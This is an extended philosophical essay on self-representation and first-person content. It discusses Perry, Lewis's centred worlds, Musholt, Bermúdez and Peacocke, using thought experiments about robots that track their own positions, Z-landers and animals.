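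None of this involves judging who is who. Anderson and Perlis illustrate this with a person who wakes up remembering life as a 300-pound football player but now has the body of a 120-pound woman. When she feels hungry, she eats. If she first had to match the hunger to her beliefs about herself, she would look for a football player to feed.

Anderson and Perlis think people work in much the same way. The senses that carry information about one's own body, such as touch and the sense of where one's limbs are, label that information with a mental token they call SR\*. Other systems, including vision and language, also use the token, which English expresses as "I". This would explain why nobody feels an itch and wonders whose it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, meaning that someone judging on such grounds cannot mistake another person for themselves.

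On this explanation, the immunity depends on how the system is wired. Imagine a rescue team of robots that share everything they perceive. JP-B4 sees a train coming, and KQ-C5 sees a tiger, from which it can hide by keeping still. If the robots do not label these perceptions by owner, JP-B4 may keep still to avoid the tiger and be crushed by the train, while KQ-C5 runs to avoid the train and is mauled by the tiger. JP-B4 might also report "I am seeing a tiger" and be wrong about who was seeing it. Anderson and Perlis accept this result and offer a weaker guarantee, which holds as long as a creature can identify itself, can assign mental states to particular individuals, and labels those states correctly when it does so. This falls well short of making such errors impossible in principle, as one should expect if the immunity depends on physical connections.

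### How little will do?

If the tie to action makes the difference, very simple machines may represent themselves. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's sound doesn't challenge this view, because it tracks the ship and needs no symbol for itself. But suppose its makers add a register, T, that records the torpedo's own depth, and a rule that raises T whenever T is too low. The torpedo represents something with T, T is about the torpedo, and whatever it does to T happens to the torpedo, so it seems to meet all three conditions.

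One could accept this. Anderson and Perlis say that they are not trying to explain consciousness, and that their account should apply equally to a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. If self-representation is a matter of organising information, it need not be rare or impressive.

Millikan offers a stricter option, which connects a name to abilities. She holds that abilities differ from mere causal dispositions because they express biological purposes. A stone that always rolls to the bottom of a hill has a disposition to do so but not an ability. This requirement rules out accidental connections, but it may not rule out the torpedo, since its makers gave it a depth control for a reason. A defender would have to explain why a purpose given by an engineer counts for less than one given by natural selection.

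A better reply is that JP-B4 needs a token for itself because it has to react to the same information differently depending on whom the information concerns. It should tow KQ-C5 if KQ-C5 is leaking, but drive if JP-B4 is leaking. The torpedo never faces this choice because all its depth readings concern the torpedo. We can describe T as a name, but we could just as well call it a depth reading and not mention the torpedo. So we can reasonably require that a self-token belong to a system that also has tokens for other things and treats them differently. This requirement would be an addition to the three conditions, though Anderson and Perlis supply the reason for it.

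Swapped motor signals cause a different difficulty. Suppose R3 and R5 each steer by their own line on the list, but each controller drives the other robot. R3's controller calculates the displacement (3,4) and sends R5 from (8,3) to (11,7). R5's controller calculates (−3,4) and sends R3 from (2,3) to (−1,7). Each controller has a token that refers to one robot and moves the other, so neither token meets the third condition.

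Perry's version allows for this because it is about what *normally* happens. In his example, a mad scientist connects the nerves from your stomach to my brain and the nerves from my stomach to your brain, so that the more I eat, the fuller you feel. Feeling full is normally a way of learning about one's own stomach, so presumably you still put the feeling in your self-notion, which now contains a mistake. By the same reasoning, the crossed robots have self-notions that contain mistakes. But if the factory had crossed every pair from the start, it would be hard to say what was normal.

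Now suppose the scientist also swaps the lines. The controller inside R3 reads (8,3), works out (−3,4), and brings R5 to (5,7). All its information is about R5, and all its actions move R5. If the system is the machine whose casing contains the controller, it has no working self-token. If the system is the controller together with the body it senses and moves, "R5" is its self-token and its controller is merely in an unusual place. Anderson and Perlis imagine someone who wakes in a laboratory and finds that they now sense and control a robot's body, and they think that person would immediately regard the body as their own. This favours the second answer, but the three conditions do not establish it, because they take for granted which thing JP-B4 is.

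Some systems never act on themselves. A weather station might record its own battery voltage under the name "S7" and do nothing about it. Since the station takes no action under that name, no such action ever misses, and the third condition, read literally, is satisfied. But the description "the station nearest the lighthouse" would satisfy it equally well if S7 happened to be that station. To distinguish the name from the description, we have to ask what would happen if the station did act, and nothing determines the answer until an engineer connects the station to something. The natural conclusion is that the station has no self-representation.

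A completely paralysed person is in a different position, because her pains still go into the right file and her decisions still have their usual connection to nerves, even if the signal gets no further. She can also draw conclusions, and Anderson and Perlis note that a thought about oneself as oneself differs from other thoughts about the same person in the inferences it permits as well as the movements it causes. No particular action is essential either. Van Leeuwen imagines aliens who never drink and ring a central scratching agency on Mars whenever they itch. We would have to define their self-notions by other things they do to themselves.

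### Does "directed at itself" assume the answer?

The third condition says that JP-B4's actions are directed at JP-B4, but a critic can ask what "directed" means. If it means only that the action ends up affecting the robot, JP-B4 could meet the condition by luck. Suppose JP-B4 has a routine for spraying whatever is in bay 4 with rust-proofing, and JP-B4 always happens to be in bay 4. The routine then always sprays JP-B4, but the robot does not represent that it is spraying itself. If "directed" means that JP-B4 intends to act on *itself*, the condition uses the notion it was supposed to explain.

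*Agency and the First Person* sets out the general form of this problem. A person can stand in a relation to herself because of some outside fact, as when she admires the writer of an anonymous essay that she herself wrote. Other relations guarantee that whoever stands in them is also their object. Adding that the person knows, or intends, that the object is herself does not turn the first kind of relation into the second. If "herself" means only the individual who happens to be the object, the addition is too weak, and if it means more, the explanation is circular.

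The defenders' best reply is to describe the actions first and the token afterwards. An observer can see that a certain sweep of the hand removes lint from the vest of whoever makes it, without knowing anything about that person's thoughts. Likewise, the instruction to drive to the shop moves whichever robot carries it out, wherever the robots are parked, whereas the spraying routine would hit KQ-C5 if the two robots changed places. Van Leeuwen argues that Perry's definition is not circular, because it uses only the ordinary relation of identity and classifies ways of finding out and ways of acting before it mentions a self-notion.

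*Agency and the First Person* offers a similar solution. To do anything, an agent has to change itself, if only by moving. We act *with* ourselves long before we act *on* ourselves as one object among others, and acting with ourselves does not require picking ourselves out. This gives the action view the starting point it needs. But the paper treats acting with oneself as a primitive form of reflexivity, which a creature can have without being able to conceive of acting on itself. Fully first-personal action also requires doing something whose very form is that of acting on oneself.

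To scratch an itch, one has to know where it is, so "SR\* itches *here*" may seem to replace one indexical, "I", with another, "here". Anderson and Perlis answer that the location can be a point on the body's own map, in a form that guides the hand and involves no concepts. They add that one must already be able to fix on a place in this way to think "here".

### Acting on oneself and saying "I"

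Perry's 1979 paper tied the shopper's new belief to speech as well as to action, identifying the state that made him stop partly by the sentence he was then ready to say, "I am making a mess". Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022) object in *For Their Eyes Only* that stopping the cart and saying something about it are different acts, and that a person can be disposed to do one without the other. For example, a driver who realises that she has to turn right at the next corner turns right without any inclination to announce it.

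Barbosa and Perini-Santos's clearest case is an experiment by Lee and Aronson with toddlers aged 13 to 16 months. The children stood on a fixed floor in a room whose walls and ceiling could move. When these moved towards a child, the scene looked as it would if the child were swaying forward, and the child swayed back to compensate. Children begin to understand personal pronouns at about 18 months, so these toddlers were not disposed to say "I am about to fall over". Barbosa and Perini-Santos nevertheless describe them as thinking that they were about to fall. That may be too generous, because the experiment shows that the toddlers corrected their balance using what they saw, but not that they had a file on themselves in which to store that information.

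People sometimes say "I" when they act, and Barbosa and Perini-Santos think the reasons are mostly social. A man on a walk with a friend remembers a doctor's appointment and says so before hurrying off, because he owes her an explanation. Another trips on the pavement and mutters "I almost fell" so that passers-by won't think him clumsy. They suggest the shopper would say "I am making a mess" for the same reason, to show anyone watching that he had not meant to spill the sugar.

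A toddler can act on information about herself without the word "I", and a robot could use the word correctly but lack that ability. If we gave JP-B4 perfect English but kept its original procedure, it would announce "I am leaking oil" and then go off to look for JP-B4. This supports defining self-representation by action and treating language as secondary. It also counts against using readiness to say "I" as a test, even for speakers who use the word correctly.

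### The robots again

By this standard, the first robot does not represent itself. It could store the instruction "take R3 to the goal", but nothing connects "R3" with its own wheels.

The second robot barely qualifies. Its R3 line represents R3 and affects how R3 moves, and this connection counts even though an engineer made it, since engineers made JP-B4's too. But the connection covers only position, so other information about R3 affects the robot no more than the same information about R5 would. The robot therefore has only one small part of what makes "JP-B4" a self-representation.

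The fourth robot has the rest, because its token both collects whatever the robot learns about R3 and guides what the robot does in response. It acquired this token through its trial move, but a robot built with the same connections would represent itself equally well. The two would differ only if someone moved their controllers into other bodies, where only the fourth robot's controller could repeat the trial and find the right line again.

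If self-representation requires a token, the third robot doesn't represent itself, because it has none. It doesn't seem to have Perry's primitive self-notion either. Perry describes this as a folder that holds several pieces of information, with no idea of oneself common to them all. But the folder is supposed to bring together information from different senses, and the third robot has only a single reading.

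Failing this test may not be a serious defect. In the revised version of her paper, Millikan doubts that even human intentions usually contain a name for oneself. People who talk to themselves say "And now to bed" without mentioning who is going. An intention guides only the person who has it, so it does not have to specify who will act. If she is right, her active self-name plays a smaller role than she first thought, and people usually act in much the same way as the third robot drives to its goal.

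## The view that location can guide action without representing the self

The third robot reaches its goal with no symbol for itself. Several philosophers think that animals, and people much of the time, also get around by using information about where things are, without representing themselves. If they are right, the fact that an animal or machine can find its way does not show that it represents itself. The argument began with an example about the weather.

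### Rain in Z-land

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines the Z-landers, who have never left Z-land and know of no other place. When it rains, they say "it is raining" and take their umbrellas. Whether this sentence is true depends only on whether it is raining in Z-land, yet no word in it stands for Z-land, and no part of the thought behind it needs to. The Z-landers see only Z-land's weather and can get wet only from Z-land's rain, so they would gain nothing by keeping track of which country it was raining in.

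Perry calls Z-land an *unarticulated constituent*, something that the truth of a thought depends on although no part of the thought stands for it. He also distinguishes what a thought is *about*, which belongs to its content, from what it merely *concerns*, which its truth is relative to. Suppose a woman phones her brother in another city, and he tells her that it is raining. Both know of many cities, and she takes him to mean his own, so his remark is about that city even though he doesn't name it. The Z-landers have no other place they could have meant, so their belief concerns Z-land without being about it.

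*Self-Concernment without Self-Reference* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) shows that Perry is not consistent on this point. In other passages, Perry writes that a statement as a whole identifies its unarticulated constituent and is about it. He reasons that the Z-landers' beliefs ought to be about Z-land because they lead to actions that make sense if it is raining there. If the Z-landers' thought as a whole refers to Z-land, then an animal's perception as a whole might refer to the animal, which would represent itself without having a symbol for itself.

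De Sá Pereira thinks that neither kind of reference takes place. He gives the Z-landers' belief a content with a gap in it, "it is raining in ___", which logicians call a propositional function. It is neither true nor false until something fills the gap, and the place where the Z-landers live does that. This explains the umbrellas just as well. He also doubts that the Z-landers could refer to Z-land if they tried, because they can't tell it apart from other countries or find it on a map. If they have the word "here", it picks out some spot inside Z-land. Time zones are a more realistic example. People told each other the time long before anyone had thought of time zones. Whether they were right depended on which part of the world they were in, but it is hard to believe that they were referring to that part of the world.

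The same reasoning applies to the thinker. When an antelope sees a lion coming, its perception is correct only if the lion is coming towards that antelope. But the antelope's eyes always show what is near the antelope, and its legs always carry the antelope away. We can take the content to be "a lion is coming towards ___", and the antelope fills the gap simply by being the animal that sees the lion. It doesn't need to keep track of whom the lion is approaching, just as the Z-landers don't need to keep track of their country.

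### Two gods and a centred world

The philosopher David Lewis gave a precise account of contents of this kind. Philosophers often represent the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Learning something then means ruling out some of these worlds. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that a person can still lack knowledge after ruling out every world except the actual one.

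David Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because each has an equally perfect view of every part of the world. If one of them found out, he would know more without having ruled out any more possible worlds.

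Some philosophers would reply that the gods are ignorant of a fact about the world after all. They believe in a second possible world, exactly like the first except that the gods have changed places, and would say that the god on the tallest mountain doesn't know which world is his. Lewis answers that even if the god knew which world was his, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he lived on.

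To represent what the gods lack, we have to mark a position inside each world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a *centred world* as a triple ⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ of a possible world, a time, and an individual. The triple includes an individual to handle cases like one that Lewis takes from W. V. Quine. A cat running from a dog wants to get onto a roof. Some possible world contains two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws, and the cat seems to both want and fear this world. We can resolve the difficulty by saying that he wants the world centred on the safe cat and fears it centred on the other. The triple includes a time to handle cases like Lewis's insomniac, who knows that he lies awake all through a certain night but wonders, at 3:49, what time it is.

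The content of "obstacle ahead" is then a set of centred worlds:

{⟨*w*, *t*, *i*⟩ : in *w*, at *t*, there is an obstacle in front of *i*}

A creature in a state with this content is right if the set includes the triple of its own world, the present time and the creature itself. The letter *i* is part of the philosopher's notation and marks the gap, but the creature needs nothing in its head that corresponds to the letter.

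We can do the same for the robots. Let *G* be the set of centred worlds in which the goal is three metres east and four metres north of the individual at the centre. The floor as it is now belongs to *G* when centred on R3, but not when centred on R5, because the goal is west of R5. A state with the content *G* would be correct in R3 and mistaken in R5, but it would direct either robot to make the same movement. Similarly, Lewis says that Hume and the deluded Heimson believe the same thing, which is true of Hume and false of Heimson, whereas Perry says that they believe different things.

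The first robot is in the same position as the gods, but with five candidates instead of two. From its list, it can rule out every arrangement of the floor except the actual one, but it can't rule out any of the five centres. The third robot can't learn from its reading where the other robots are. But only one robot can be at (2,3) in any arrangement, so the reading leaves one possible centre in each.

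Lewis also shows why action depends on the centre. Suppose Lingens knows that one amnesiac is lost in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and another in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up, and that he is one of the two. If both men go down, only the man at Stanford escapes. Lingens can't classify this outcome as good or bad until he knows which man he would be in it, so ranking worlds doesn't help him. He needs to rank positions within worlds. Lewis points out that decision theory needs hardly any change to allow this, since the agent can assign probabilities and values to centred worlds just as it did to worlds.

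Although this seems to support leaving the self out of the content, Lewis drew what looks like the opposite conclusion. He held that to believe anything is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does, and so has, in Lewis's words, "a partial opinion as to who he is". On this reading, the third robot ascribes to itself the property of being at (2,3). But the first robot's list would also be a self-ascription, of the property of sharing a floor with five robots arranged in a certain way. Anything with beliefs would represent itself, so there would be no point in asking which robots do.

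Holton (2005), in *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes*, separates two moves in Lewis's account of belief. Lewis changes the contents of belief from propositions to properties, and he moves the self out of the content and into the believer's attitude to it, so that believers "self-ascribe" properties. Holton asks whether self-ascribing a property is the same as thinking "I am so-and-so", and if it is, what the "I" denotes. Lewis doesn't say. One can read him as meaning only that we should check each belief against the individual who has it, just as we check a rain gauge against the weather where it stands. The gauge doesn't have to represent its location for us to do this. Lewis's notation shows that a content with no self in it makes sense and can be true or false, but not that the antelope's perceptions have such contents, because it would describe them equally well if they had "I" in them.

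### Information about the self and symbols for it

The philosopher Kristina Musholt argues that perception does not explicitly represent the self. *Self-consciousness and nonconceptual content* (Musholt, 2013) distinguishes "implicit self-related information" from "explicit self-representation". A mental state represents something explicitly if part of the state refers to it. Information about a thing is implicit if no part of the state refers to the thing, but the state's context and function still tie the information to it. When a squirrel sees a branch within jumping distance, the information is about the squirrel's own reach, but nothing in its perception has to refer to the squirrel.

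Musholt gives several reasons for this view in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?* (2015). A creature always perceives the world from its own perspective, so recording whose perspective it is would be an unnecessary burden. Having a perspective is also different from being aware of having one. The argument about burden is weaker than it looks, since the robot JP-B4 needed only one extra symbol to keep a file on itself. It works better as a warning to theorists. If we can explain everything the squirrel does without giving it a symbol for itself, its behaviour gives us no reason to suppose it has one.

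Musholt also appeals to immunity to error through misidentification. When someone sees a tree and judges "I am facing a tree", Musholt explains the immunity by the absence of anyone in the experience whom the perceiver could mistake for herself. The judgement adds a concept of oneself to information that already concerned the person who had it, without identifying anyone. Anderson and Perlis explained the same immunity in nearly the opposite way, by supposing that certain senses attach the self-token to everything they deliver. Both explanations seem to work. When the philosopher John Schwenkler asked whether she thought no rival account could explain the immunity, Musholt replied that she was not sure she had a convincing argument for so strong a claim.

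Schwenkler himself thinks that vision does represent the perceiver's position, and he appeals to the experience of moving. When a passenger's train is standing at a platform and the train beside it pulls out, she may seem for a second or two to be moving. Her experience seems to misrepresent *her*, and it could hardly do that without representing her. Musholt suggests instead that the passenger experiences motion in a way that only ever concerns the person having the experience. In Lewis's terms, the content is the set of centred worlds in which the individual at the centre is moving, and the experience is mistaken because the passenger is not moving. This reply is sound as far as it goes. It allows the experience to be wrong about how she is moving but never about who is moving, which seems to fit the example.

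François Recanati defended a related view in *Perspectival Thought* (2007). He holds that we should evaluate a thought in relation to a situation that includes the thinker, the time and the place, none of which has to appear in the thought's content. Musholt accepts much of this, but she objects that Recanati doesn't explain how a creature gets from implicit information to thoughts with "I" in them. Her own explanation draws on developmental psychology and the fact that people are social beings.

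De Sá Pereira finds a weakness in Musholt's definition. If context conveys the same fact that an explicit symbol would, her opponents can say that the squirrel's perception implicitly represents the squirrel. Musholt could not then object that no part of the perception refers to the squirrel, because her opponents never claimed that any part did. De Sá Pereira would instead remove the self from the content altogether and leave the gap. Both sides agree that the perception contains no symbol for the squirrel, but they disagree about whether to call the squirrel an implicit part of the content or a thing the content is true of. This dispute is somewhat odd, because the squirrel jumps in the same way on either description.

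### The point from which one sees

Whoever sees a room sees it from somewhere, with some things near and others far, some on the left and others on the right. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, called the origin of these directions the zero-point and placed it in the living body. Perhaps this point represents the perceiver and is the symbol we overlooked.

The robots suggest otherwise. Because engineers put R3 at the origin of its own coordinates, the numbers for the goal and the other robots give distances from R3. The controller doesn't have to store an entry for R3, which would always be (0,0) and add no information. Anderson and Perlis used the origin to decide what JP-B4 should store under its own name, but the name was an additional symbol that the origin could not have replaced.

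In a special issue of the journal *Theoria* (2026), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher argues that perception doesn't have a single origin. Someone reaching for a cup needs to know where it is relative to the hand, and someone kicking a ball needs to know where it is relative to the foot. A player who catches an American football and then punts it has to coordinate positions relative to the eyes, the hands and the foot. Following José Luis Bermúdez, Gallagher adds that we also have to keep track of our limbs relative to one another and of our whole body relative to gravity. The sense of one's own body seems to have no origin at all, since my hand is not closer to me than my foot in the way that one book can be closer to me than another.

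Some evidence points the other way. Bertossa and colleagues (2008) interviewed 67 people about where the "I" that perceives is, and 83 per cent placed it in the head, midway behind the eyes. Gallagher objects that the interviewers first asked how far things were from "you" and then switched to "the I", which encouraged people to look for a small object inside themselves. Alsmith and Longo instead asked people to stop a moving pointer when it was aimed at them. People mostly chose the upper face or the upper chest, depending on which the pointer reached first.

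If a person uses several origins at once, and which one matters depends on whether she is reaching or kicking, no single origin can be her symbol for herself. This supports Musholt's view, though Gallagher agrees with it only partly. He thinks we experience our own bodies as having thickness and depth, and he doesn't deny that perception has a subject. In the same issue, Bermúdez replies that the real question is what it is like for experience to be *from* a point, not whether we experience the body *as* one. Even if he is right, an experience can be from a point without representing it, just as a photograph doesn't show the spot it was taken from.

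### When a system needs a symbol for itself

De Sá Pereira continues the story of Z-land to explore when creatures would need a symbol for themselves. Anthropologists give the Z-landers mobile phones. Once the Z-landers start describing the weather to people in other countries, "it is raining" is no longer enough, and they have to learn to think of Z-land as one place among several.

His example for the self is a companion who has lost her glasses and asks, "Is that a predator coming?" He thinks nobody could answer without referring to her own point of view. That seems wrong if the two are standing side by side, because "yes, a lion" will do for both of them, just as "it is raining" does for two Z-landers. The person answering would have to distinguish herself from her companion if the lion were coming towards only one of them. A system therefore needs a symbol for itself only when it has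 to tell its own case from others', and this test also separates JP-B4 from the torpedo.

The second robot doesn't meet this condition, even though its list has entries for five robots, because it never has to tell them apart. Its steering responds only to R3's entry, so if we deleted the other four, it would drive exactly as before. The engineer distinguished R3 from the others when she chose which entry to connect to the steering, and her wiring has kept that choice fixed, as geography did for the Z-landers. The R3 entry still refers to R3, but the robot doesn't need it as a symbol for itself.

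Suppose the engineer adds a rule that the robot must stop whenever any robot on the list is less than a metre away. The second robot is itself on the list, as R3, and its distance from itself is zero, so it never moves again unless R3's entry is exempt. If the engineer exempts that entry, she has again distinguished the robot from the others herself. But if the entries arrive under new names every morning, the robot has to find out which one to exempt and mark it. It then needs what the fourth robot acquired by its trial move.

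The third robot needs no symbol for itself, because all its information concerns R3. If a sensor gave it the displacement (3,4) directly, it would still reach the goal, even though it would represent only the goal's direction and distance and not its own position on the floor. But if a controller broadcast orders to all five robots, such as "the robot at (8,3) must stop", the third robot would have to compare each order with its own position reading and ignore those meant for others. Its reading would then function partly as a self-symbol. The robot could not keep a lasting file under that reading, though, because its position would change as it moved, which is the reason Perry gave about "here".

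The test can show when we have reason to credit a system with a symbol for itself, but a system may also have such a symbol without needing it. If every other robot broke down, JP-B4 would have no others to distinguish itself from, but its token would still be in its memory. De Sá Pereira accepts that whether a given animal represents itself is an empirical question. The argument from Z-land removes only one common reason for thinking that it does.

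### Must the information be somewhere?

One might object that the third robot drives the right way only if the reading gives its own position, and that its success would be inexplicable unless something in the robot represented that fact.

The objection requires too much, as a kitchen clock in Lisbon shows. People catch trains by the clock, which is right only for Lisbon's time zone, but no part of it represents Lisbon or the time zone. It gives the right time because someone set it there and left it on the wall. If its owner takes it to Tokyo, it will be wrong even though nothing inside it has changed. A phone that travels with its owner does store a time zone, because it has to distinguish the present one from the others and can get it wrong. Like the clock, the third robot relies on how it was set up. Its reading concerns R3 because the engineers put the sensor and the wheels on the same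 body. No part of the robot takes this arrangement as input, so the arrangement doesn't guide anything in the way a representation does.

If a machine had to encode every fact it relied on, the third robot would also have to represent that the floor is flat and that its wheels grip. An encoded fact is also useless unless the robot can apply it correctly. If that ability had to be encoded too, the robot would need another encoding to apply the first, and so on without end. Some part of the machine therefore has to work without further encoding.

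Christopher Peacocke raises a subtler worry about an animal that sees a pond on the left and feels thirsty. To act sensibly, it seems to need to register that the pond is on the left of the very animal that is thirsty. Centred worlds make this extra step unnecessary. If the perception and the thirst are each modelled as a set of centred worlds, an animal that belongs at the centre of both sets also belongs at the centre of their overlap. A system that treats everything it receives as concerning one individual can therefore combine the two without a name for that individual. The method fails when information identifies its subject by name. The third robot cannot use "R3's battery is low", because it has no information linking that report and the reading (2,3) to the same machine.

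No sharp line separates an arrangement that merely works from a symbol that the machine consults. An engineer might store "my name is R3" in a memory cell that the program reads a thousand times a second and never changes. The cell looks like a symbol, but it does no more than a piece of wire would. Whether it is one depends on whether the rest of the program could use a different name in that cell sensibly, as a phone can use a different time zone.

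## The view that there is self-representation without concepts

A one-year-old has no word for herself and presumably no concept of a self, but something in her mind may still stand for her. Some philosophers hold that perception and memory can represent a creature as itself long before it can think "I". They call such content *nonconceptual* because a creature can have it without the concepts we would need to state it. For example, a baby can see that one toy is further away than another without having the concept of distance. On this view, a squirrel might likewise see a branch as within *its* reach.

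### The circle around "I"

The main argument for such content starts with the word "I", which we use to express self-conscious thoughts. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), Bermúdez argues that it is circular to explain the ability to have these thoughts as the ability to use "I". Someone can apply Kaplan's rule, that "I" refers to whoever produces it, without having a thought about herself as herself. A woman who hears an old recording of her own voice may know that "I" refers to the speaker without realizing that she was the speaker. To use "I" as other people do, she has to know that she herself is producing the word, which is already a self-conscious thought.

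Bermúdez accepts the rule as an account of what "I" means, but he sees a problem in explaining what it takes to understand the word, and a worse one in explaining how anyone learns it. He assumes that if people have an ability, there must be some explanation of how they can acquire it in normal development. A child learning "I" has to grasp, roughly, "This word refers to me when I intend to refer to myself." If nobody can think such a thing before mastering "I", no child can ever learn the word. He argues that innate grammar doesn't help, because theories of it deal with syntax. They treat "I" as one more referring expression and do not explain how a child comes to understand what is special about it.

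His solution is to reject the principle that we can analyse a kind of thought only by analysing the ability to put it into words. If children can represent themselves as themselves before they can talk, they can use that ability to learn "I". This is a good reason to expect some such ability in creatures that go on to say "I", but it doesn't show what the ability consists in or whether squirrels have it.

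One candidate is an account by the British philosopher Hugh Mellor, which Bermúdez discusses at length. A hungry animal has a belief, which we would express as "I am facing food now", that makes it eat what is in front of it. The belief is true if there is food in front of whichever animal has it. Mellor thinks nothing in the animal has to stand for the animal. The belief can combine only with the animal's own hunger and move only its own jaws, and these causal connections determine which animal it is about. Bermúdez thinks the account fails, but he keeps the idea that first-person thought doesn't require language. Mellor's animal is also hard to distinguish from the antelope whose perception has a gap where the antelope would be, so anyone who thinks animals represent themselves has to find something more in them.

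### Seeing one's own movement

Bermúdez looks for self-representation without concepts first in perception, where he relies on the American psychologist James Gibson. Gibson held that our eyes inform us about ourselves as well as the outside world. Parts of the body, such as the nose, border the visual field. When we move, the whole scene flows past in a pattern that depends on where we are heading, and when we stop, the flow stops. Gibson called this way of sensing one's own movement *visual kinesthesis*. He also thought that we directly see *affordances*, the possibilities for action that things offer to a particular kind of animal. For example, firm, level ground supports a horse, whereas a pond supports a water bug but not a horse.

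The moving room, where toddlers swayed to correct for a movement they were not making, shows how strongly this flow affects us. Adults in the room usually keep their balance, but they lose it if they stand on a beam. In another experiment, Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues put young animals and children on a strong glass floor. An opaque surface lay directly under one half of the glass, and a similar surface lay some distance below the other half. Infant rats and snow-leopard cubs preferred the shallow side. Children who could crawl or walk moved about normally there but froze on the deep side, even though they could feel the solid glass beneath them. Eleanor Gibson concluded that they perceived depth and were afraid of heights, whereas James Gibson thought they simply saw a place to fall off.

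If he was right, what the children saw was partly a fact about themselves. Bermúdez argues that their perception therefore has first-person content, and he compares it to Perry's example of the bear. My belief that a bear is about to attack me explains why I run away, because it is directly relevant to what I should do. Seeing an edge as a place to fall off is just as relevant to what the child should do. Bermúdez applies this argument only to creatures whose behaviour we cannot explain as a fixed response to a stimulus. A *Sphex* wasp may steer by the flow of the scene, but its routines are so rigid that we need not credit it with representations at all.

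The restriction is sensible, but the step from action to first-person content is doubtful. A perception with the content "there is a drop in front of ___" would stop a child at the edge just as reliably. Musholt, in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, shares Bermúdez's hope of explaining self-consciousness from nonconceptual beginnings but denies that perception represents the self. Schwenkler (2009), in *Space and Self-Awareness*, criticises the use of the moving room. The swaying shows that the eyes pick up information about one's own movement, but the person doesn't have to *see* herself as moving. The brain might use this information to correct posture without any awareness, or to produce a feeling of imbalance that is not visual.

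Bermúdez (2001) also finds primitive self-consciousness in bodily awareness, spatial reasoning and dealings with other people. Bodily awareness looks promising because nobody feels anyone else's limbs from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bill Brewer that sensations are plainly properties of oneself, and that one feels them at places in a body, so one perceives that body as oneself. Michael Martin objects that someone thinking an I-thought can plainly tell that it is about her, whereas she can feel her body and still coherently wonder whether she *is* that body, as Descartes did. A squirrel cannot wonder about this, so the objection counts more against deriving the concept "I" from bodily feeling than against a simpler self-representation in squirrels. On Bermúdez's own later account, however, our sense that a body is ours consists only in feeling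 sensations at places in it and being disposed to judge that it is ours. A creature without concepts cannot make that judgment, so it would have only the located sensations.

Animals that find their way by an inner map are the obvious candidates for self-representation without concepts in spatial reasoning. Christopher Peacocke's account of self-representation gives reason to doubt that such an animal must know where *it* is on the map, even though this seems necessary.

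### From "here" to a file on oneself

In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), Peacocke distinguishes three degrees of self-representation, which Schellenberg sets out as Degrees 0, 1 and 2 in *De Se Content and De Hinc Content* (2016). A creature at Degree 0 is conscious and perceives its surroundings but does not represent itself. Peacocke's example is a creature that lives in a liquid, absorbs food as it passes through nutritious regions, and releases chemicals when it comes close to an object of a dangerous shape. It can represent something as being in a certain direction from *here*, and it can keep track of where here is on a map, but it never represents anything as being in a certain direction from *itself*.

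A creature at Degree 1 perceives a tree as in front of it and the sun as to its right. Peacocke thinks such a perception contains a nonconceptual element, which he writes *i*, that refers to whoever has the perception. Unlike the *i* in a centred world, this one is part of the creature's mental state. The creature can have such a perception without seeing or feeling its body, or picking itself out by any description. At Degree 2, it also has the concept we express with "I", "me" and "mine".

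Schellenberg calls the content at Degree 0 *de hinc*, Latin for "from here", and explains it with maps. A map may have no dot for the creature's position, an unlabelled dot, a dot labelled "Sam", one labelled "here", or one labelled "me". A Degree 0 creature can use any of these except the last. Similarly, it can remember that a certain place was cold, but not that it was itself in a cold place.

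Degree 0 is important because, if such creatures are possible, an animal can represent where it is, and follow its own progress across the map, without representing itself. That would contradict the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a creature has all of "I", "here" and "now" or none of them. On his view, any animal with a "here" on its map also represents itself.

Peacocke and Schellenberg disagree about how much such a creature could do. Peacocke describes one that changes colour or releases chemicals but does not act by moving its body, while Schellenberg thinks that it could move about and act much as we do. Someone who sees a coin from an angle can still see that it is round, but only by allowing for where she is looking from. To do this, she has to represent that place as the point from which she is looking and would reach for the coin. Her representation has to include up, down,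 left and right from that point, but labelling the point "me" would not help her reach more accurately.

The third robot supports Schellenberg's view, since it drives to its goal using only the goal's position and its own. But Peacocke's degrees apply to conscious creatures, and the robot is presumably not conscious, so the robots fit his scale only in terms of the information they contain.

In Peacocke's account, a creature with *i* can also keep a *self-file*. Psychologists use a similar idea to explain how we keep track of objects. According to *Mental Files in Psychology, Philosophy, and Linguistics*, the visual system opens files on particular things, follows them over time and updates information about their features. Peacocke's self-file does the same for the creature that has it. Suppose an animal sees something coming towards it, remembers an earlier encounter, and is aware of stepping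 aside. Each of these states contains an *i*, and once they enter the file, the animal can treat them all as about one individual. Karen Neander, discussing Peacocke's book in the same journal as Schellenberg, remains sceptical that *i* exists.

A creature needs a self-file if it has to combine information about itself that it gets in different ways or at different places, and keep that information separate from similar information about others. As Perry pointed out, "here" cannot link the information in such a file.

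### Does seeing place the perceiver in the scene?

If Peacocke is right, ordinary vision already contains an *i*. Schwenkler, in *Vision, Self-Location, and the Phenomenology of the ‘Point of View’*, agrees that we can see where we are. He imagines Vashti, whom kidnappers have blindfolded and tied to a chair. When they remove the blindfold, she judges that she is in a red room, that there is a lamp to her left, and that people rarely use the room. She infers the last of these from the dust. But Schwenkler thinks the lamp can simply look as if it is to *her* left, without any inference, even if no part of her body is in view.

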